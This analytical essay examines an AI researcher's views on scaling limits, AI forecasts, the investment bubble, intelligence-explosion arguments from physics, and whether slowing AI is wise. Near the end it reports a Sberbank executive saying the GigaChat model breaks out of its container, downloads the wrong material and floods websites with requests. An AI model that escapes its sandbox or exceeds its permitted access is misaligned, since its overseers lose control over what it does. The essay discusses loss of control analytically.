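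Markov expected much the same. He called adding data and computing power the simplest way to improve models for the time being, but said that it could not go on for long, because the returns would gradually shrink. Abilities would keep growing all the same. He named several constraints:

- **Data.** The world's stock of digitised text grows more slowly than computing power, and he thought that developers might run short very soon.
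- **Energy.** Nobody can build power stations as fast as training budgets have been growing. He regarded this as an engineering problem that people will probably solve, perhaps with chips that work more like the brain, which runs on 20 watts.
- **Long texts.** In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, full self-attention compares every token with every other. A text twice as long takes four times the work.

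He also listed ways to get more out of the same data. Developers can have models generate artificial examples, put the training material in a better order, or damage a text and train the model to restore it. One text can be damaged in many ways, so it provides many training examples.

A year later, the evidence supports him on the direction of change, though perhaps not on its speed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the company's loss curve. Loss has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Kaplan wrote that in recent years capabilities have grown mainly through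 better methods (algorithmic progress) rather than more computing.

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the very strongest may well have used more.

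Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need the same chips to test new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, if a company doubles only its research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If it also doubles its computing, the rate doubles.

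Anthropic's spending fits this picture. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $140 million. One quarter's spending would pay for about seventy such runs, so most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments and serving customers. So the energy constraint Markov described still applies, even if the final training runs are smaller than people thought.

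Progress has not slowed even though returns from scaling have shrunk. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of capability, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Markov had mentioned chains of reasoning in his interview as a feature of AI agents, but he did not suggest that they would speed up progress.

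### Forecasts and money in 2026

Most other forecasters were too cautious as well. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
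| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person needs | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

By Todd's count, the general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, did worst. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof.

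Simon and the young Minsky made the opposite mistake of predicting too much, and a winter is less likely when a technology advances faster than forecast. But company leaders, not superforecasters, raise the money for data centres, and Todd found them slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. AI companies could still earn less than their investors need, even if the technology is advancing faster than almost anyone predicted.

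Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, cited estimates that $800 billion a year is going into AI infrastructure. That is eight times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July, though the comparison is rough, because the same data centres serve other companies and will last for years. In a CNN interview reproduced in Russian in *Пузырь ИИ скоро лопнет?* (Овчинский, 2026), Gensler called the AI boom a bubble and said it would probably burst and cause a recession before the presidential election of 2028. He cited as precedents the railways, electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s.

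Those precedents support Markov's view fairly well, since in each case investors lost fortunes but the public used the technology more than before. They are less reassuring for people whose work depends on the investment. After the internet crash of 2000, people kept going online, but telecommunications companies that had borrowed to lay cable went bankrupt, and building stopped for years. AI laboratories that need billions of dollars every quarter are more like those companies than like the users.

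Sberbank, Markov's employer, has reported only good news. Its head, German Gref, said in November that AI had made progress in 2026 unlike any in the previous three years, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he had told investors that the bank had earned about 1.5 trillion roubles (roughly $18 billion) from AI in three years, as Sukhorukov (Сухоруков, 2026) reports in *1,5 трлн рублей от ИИ, инвестиции в продление жизни, продажа активов*. Gref was speaking for a company that sells AI, and Markov, who builds AI there, has the same interest in the technology's future.

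The correction that Markov thought probable may already have begun. Technology shares were falling in the autumn of 2026, and the Roscongress Foundation, which organises Russia's main business forums, expects the AI bubble to collapse in the first half of 2027, according to Москва 24's *Росконгресс спрогнозировал схлопывание пузыря ИИ в первом полугодии 2027 года* (2026). Spending has not yet fallen. If it does, the laboratories' research budgets will be a better test of Markov's forecast than the number of chatbot users.

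## Why does he reject forecasts of an intelligence explosion?

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

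Markov told Наука и инновации in December 2025 that he viewed popular fears about AI, from the *Terminator* films to the intelligence explosion, with great irony. He said models would not learn to improve themselves and outpace us, for "quite objective reasons", and called the scenario slightly unscientific fiction. But he also said people should not take such forecasts lightly or let things take their course.

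He did not list the objective reasons, but earlier in the same answer he had named Bremermann's limit, Landauer's principle and algorithmic complexity as barriers that nobody could overcome without revising the whole of physics. He concluded that nobody can increase a system's intellectual power to infinity. These barriers are presumably the reasons he meant, perhaps along with the shortages of data and energy he also mentioned. He did not appeal to the failed predictions of the 1960s, although he knows that history well. In the 2018 lecture, Markov called universal AI hypothetical and did not discuss machines escaping control.

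### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases information. A memory cell holding one bit is in one of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one, and the cell's entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T* they do this by absorbing heat of at least

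*E* = *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so a machine with the same power supply could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note they call rough, that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ calculations. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, the brain would be doing about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy reached a similar figure in 2020, but thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible.

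A calculation also erases more than one bit. A chip that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten to cover the intermediate steps. They estimate that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ calculations per joule.

| Machine running on 20 watts | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Chip of early 2025 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain (central estimate) | 10¹⁵ |
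| Conventional computer at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10²⁰ |

On these figures, a computer at the limit would do 700,000 times as many calculations as a brain on the same power, or 7,000 times as many with Carlsmith's highest estimate. A machine can also use more than 20 watts. A gigawatt of chips at 2025 efficiency could in principle do 10²² calculations a second, as many as ten million brains. Landauer's principle clearly leaves room for machines far above the human level, although raw calculation isn't the same as intelligence. The principle applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory use less energy, though nobody has built one of practical use.

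### Bremermann's limit and algorithmic complexity

Bremermann's limit concerns the speed of computation. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the quantum rule that a system needs energy to change quickly. He found that a mass *m* can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Markov mentions the Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998 as the modern version. Under this theorem, a system with energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to move to a clearly different state. Either ceiling is roughly 10³⁵ times the estimate for the brain, so it doesn't constrain any machine now planned.

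Algorithmic complexity is mathematical, so no revision of physics would change it. Markov uses the same phrase for how a transformer's work grows with the square of the text's length, so he probably means how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. The extreme case is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem with *n* parts, a computer 700,000 times faster can handle only about 19 more parts in the same time. This argument is better than the two based on physical limits because it applies to machines of any size. However, it applies only to a given method, and people often find better methods or settle for good approximate answers, as with AlphaGo, which played Go without searching all the possible games.

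In Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, a physicist who moved into AI also appeals to physics, objecting that extreme scenarios deal with what is logically possible rather than physically possible. That is a fair objection to anyone who expects infinite growth, but Good's argument doesn't need it, and ordinary explosions also obey the laws of physics and stop when their fuel runs out.

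### How much room is left?

Davidson and colleagues agree with Markov that growth must level off, and add that it could slow long before it reaches any physical limit. But they also estimate how far growth could go before it levels off. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. They measure progress in "effective compute", which treats a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of hardware.

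Their estimates are 13 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip design, and 5 for chip production using solar power collected on Earth. The total is 24, or 33 if chip production uses all the sun's energy.

The software figure is the shakiest. It rests on a guess that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ calculations of training, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning, so matching human efficiency would gain 5 orders of magnitude. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 12, which puts the midpoint of the total at 13. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. With 10²⁶ as the starting point, the first gain shrinks from 5 orders to 2 and the midpoint falls to 10. That would still be a ten-billion-fold improvement, if the rest of the guess is roughly right.

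Time may be a bigger obstacle than physics. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that energy efficiency can improve only 200-fold with the current type of chip. Markov thinks conventional electronics is near the end of its development and that something fundamentally different might replace it in 10 to 20 years. If he is right, hardware won't improve explosively before then. This delay doesn't apply to software, because a laboratory can install a better program on the chips it already has.

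Whether software could improve explosively depends on two numbers. The first is how much progress speeds up when only research labour doubles, which is a factor of 1.46 in Tadepalli's model. The second is how much harder each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one, since researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then makes research 1.46 times faster. If it also makes the next doubling more than 1.46 times as hard to find, progress slows down. If the next doubling is less than 1.46 times as hard, progress speeds up until something else limits it. Nobody knows the second number well enough to settle the question, and the physical limits described by Landauer and Bremermann don't determine it.

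### The argument in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so part of Good's feedback loop already exists. Sberbank has been working on a modest version. In June 2026 it presented a "self-evolving" agent that is supposed to improve its own performance without constant manual adjustment (www1.ru, *AI taught to self-evolve*, 2026). Getting better at office work is far from designing a successor, but Markov can hardly object to self-improvement itself, only to the idea that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

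In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is real evidence for his forecast, but a computer can check a proof, whereas a new way of training a model may need a long and expensive experiment to show whether it works.

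The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, whereas Markov calls such an explosion unrealisable.

Markov does argue from history when he writes about jobs. In his column *Грозит ли ИИ горем от ума* ("Is AI Too Clever for Its Own Good?", 2026) in the magazine *Эксперт*, he says that the world had about 100 programmers in the late 1940s, and that there are vastly more today even though each produces a hundred times as much in the same time. He adds that photography did not put an end to painting. He admits that people whose skills lose their value, like the weavers after the Jacquard loom, often can't do the new jobs, but he does not expect mass unemployment.

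This reasoning doesn't carry over to an intelligence explosion. New jobs went to people because the machines couldn't do them, and Good's machine could.

The failed forecasts of the 1960s are more relevant, and Good's own date belongs among them. They are a good reason to distrust researchers who see a program do one impressive thing and conclude that a program that does everything is near. Unlike Simon and Minsky, today's forecasters have a record of steady improvement across many tasks to extrapolate from, though they can still be wrong about where the trend leads. A missed date shows only that the timing was wrong. Good's main claim was that if a machine becomes better than people at designing machines, rapid improvement will follow. Nobody has built such a machine, so the claim remains untested.

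### The risks he takes seriously

Markov told Наука и инновации that the public looks in the wrong places for the real risks of AI. His first example was research on face recognition by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial programs could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Markov blamed unbalanced training examples. He imagined such a system at an airport or a cash machine, where it would regularly delay a large group of people or refuse them service.

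The programs in that study guessed people's sex, though, rather than identifying them. When the US standards institute NIST tested identification in 2019, it found that differences between demographic groups were largest for false matches, where a program mistakes one person for another. Many programs made this mistake 10 to 100 times more often with Asian and African American faces than with white ones. A false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, which is worse than the delays Markov describes.

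His second example was the British Post Office. From 1999 its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The people who ran the branches had to cover these shortfalls themselves, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of crimes such as theft and false accounting. Markov mentions one confirmed suicide, but the public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Horizon did not use AI, but Markov is concerned with any algorithm whose decisions people cannot challenge.

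He gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because somebody mistyped the customer's date of birth. The system is a trade secret, so the customer can't check it. Markov says such a decision can affect a life as much as a court verdict, but a defendant in court can at least see the evidence and get a lawyer. Horizon's victims formally had those rights, but the rights helped them little because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the Post Office resisted disclosing what it knew about the faults.

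Markov wants transparent algorithms, checks on data and a way to appeal. He points to self-driving vehicles, which must pass stricter certification than ordinary ones. Some of this already exists in European data protection law, which since 2018 has given people the right to contest serious decisions that a computer makes alone and to have a human review them.

These are real harms, but they don't show that the fear of losing control is misplaced. Control could also fail without any explosion. Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI at Sberbank, told Вести in October 2026 that American companies' PR departments had created the talk of AI escaping its limits. He then said that GigaChat also breaks out of its container, downloads the wrong material and floods a website with requests. Frolov considers this manageable and treats it like any other software defect. That may be right for GigaChat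 today, but unlike ordinary defects, breaking out of containers is something a model might get better at as it improves. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, sounded less relaxed two weeks later, when he called the pace of AI development one of the biggest challenges and a cause for alarm, according to the news agency ПРАЙМ.

### Would slowing down be dangerous?

Markov responds to people who want to slow AI down by arguing that risk management requires looking at every scenario. He complains that people talk a lot about AI escaping control but never about what might happen if society deliberately held it back. He compares holding AI back to a "collective lobotomy" and to braking sharply at high speed.

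Markov says that nobody in the nineteenth century could have destroyed humanity, even by blowing up all the world's gunpowder. Nuclear weapons made catastrophe more likely in the twentieth century, but countries built a complicated system of checks, controls and safety rules that reduced the chance of their use. Biotechnology is now a further danger. People's ability to manage these powers grows more slowly than the powers themselves, because biological evolution is slow, and culture and institutions can't make up the difference without better tools. He thinks AI is the tool they need, and that a society that gave it up would face the next danger "intellectually disarmed".

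He also sees regulators as a threat. A law on artificial intelligence sounds to him a bit like a law on matrix multiplication. He says that if developers obeyed every requirement of the European Union's AI Act, large language models would never appear.

The nuclear comparison weakens his argument, however, because the controls he praises deliberately slowed things down. Governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, agreed in 1968 to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and let inspectors into reactors and enrichment plants. Nuclear physics and nuclear power continued. People who want a slower pace for AI mostly ask for something similar. The pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 was to last only six months and explicitly did not cover AI development in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a more general version in 2002, which was to hold back dangerous technologies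 and speed up protective ones. Under that rule, developers could continue working on AI that designs vaccines but would delay AI that designs its own successors.

The two sides are really disagreeing about a comparison. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that more advanced AI would have prevented, *d* the length of the delay in years, and *r* the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. For small risks, the delay makes catastrophe less likely overall if

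*r* > *q* × *d*

If *q* is one in a thousand, a delay of six months costs one chance in 2,000. It is worth having if it makes an AI catastrophe less likely by more than that. (The figures are only an illustration, and they leave out ordinary benefits such as new medicines.)

Markov's best answer would be that *r* is small because rivals would not wait. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said that a new "nuclear club" of countries with their own large language models was forming (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, Reuters). A country that wants to join is unlikely to pause alone. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country or company, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes the rivals.

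Markov could also argue that *r* is close to zero because an intelligence explosion is impossible. But then his case against slowing down depends on his argument from physics, which rules out only endless growth.
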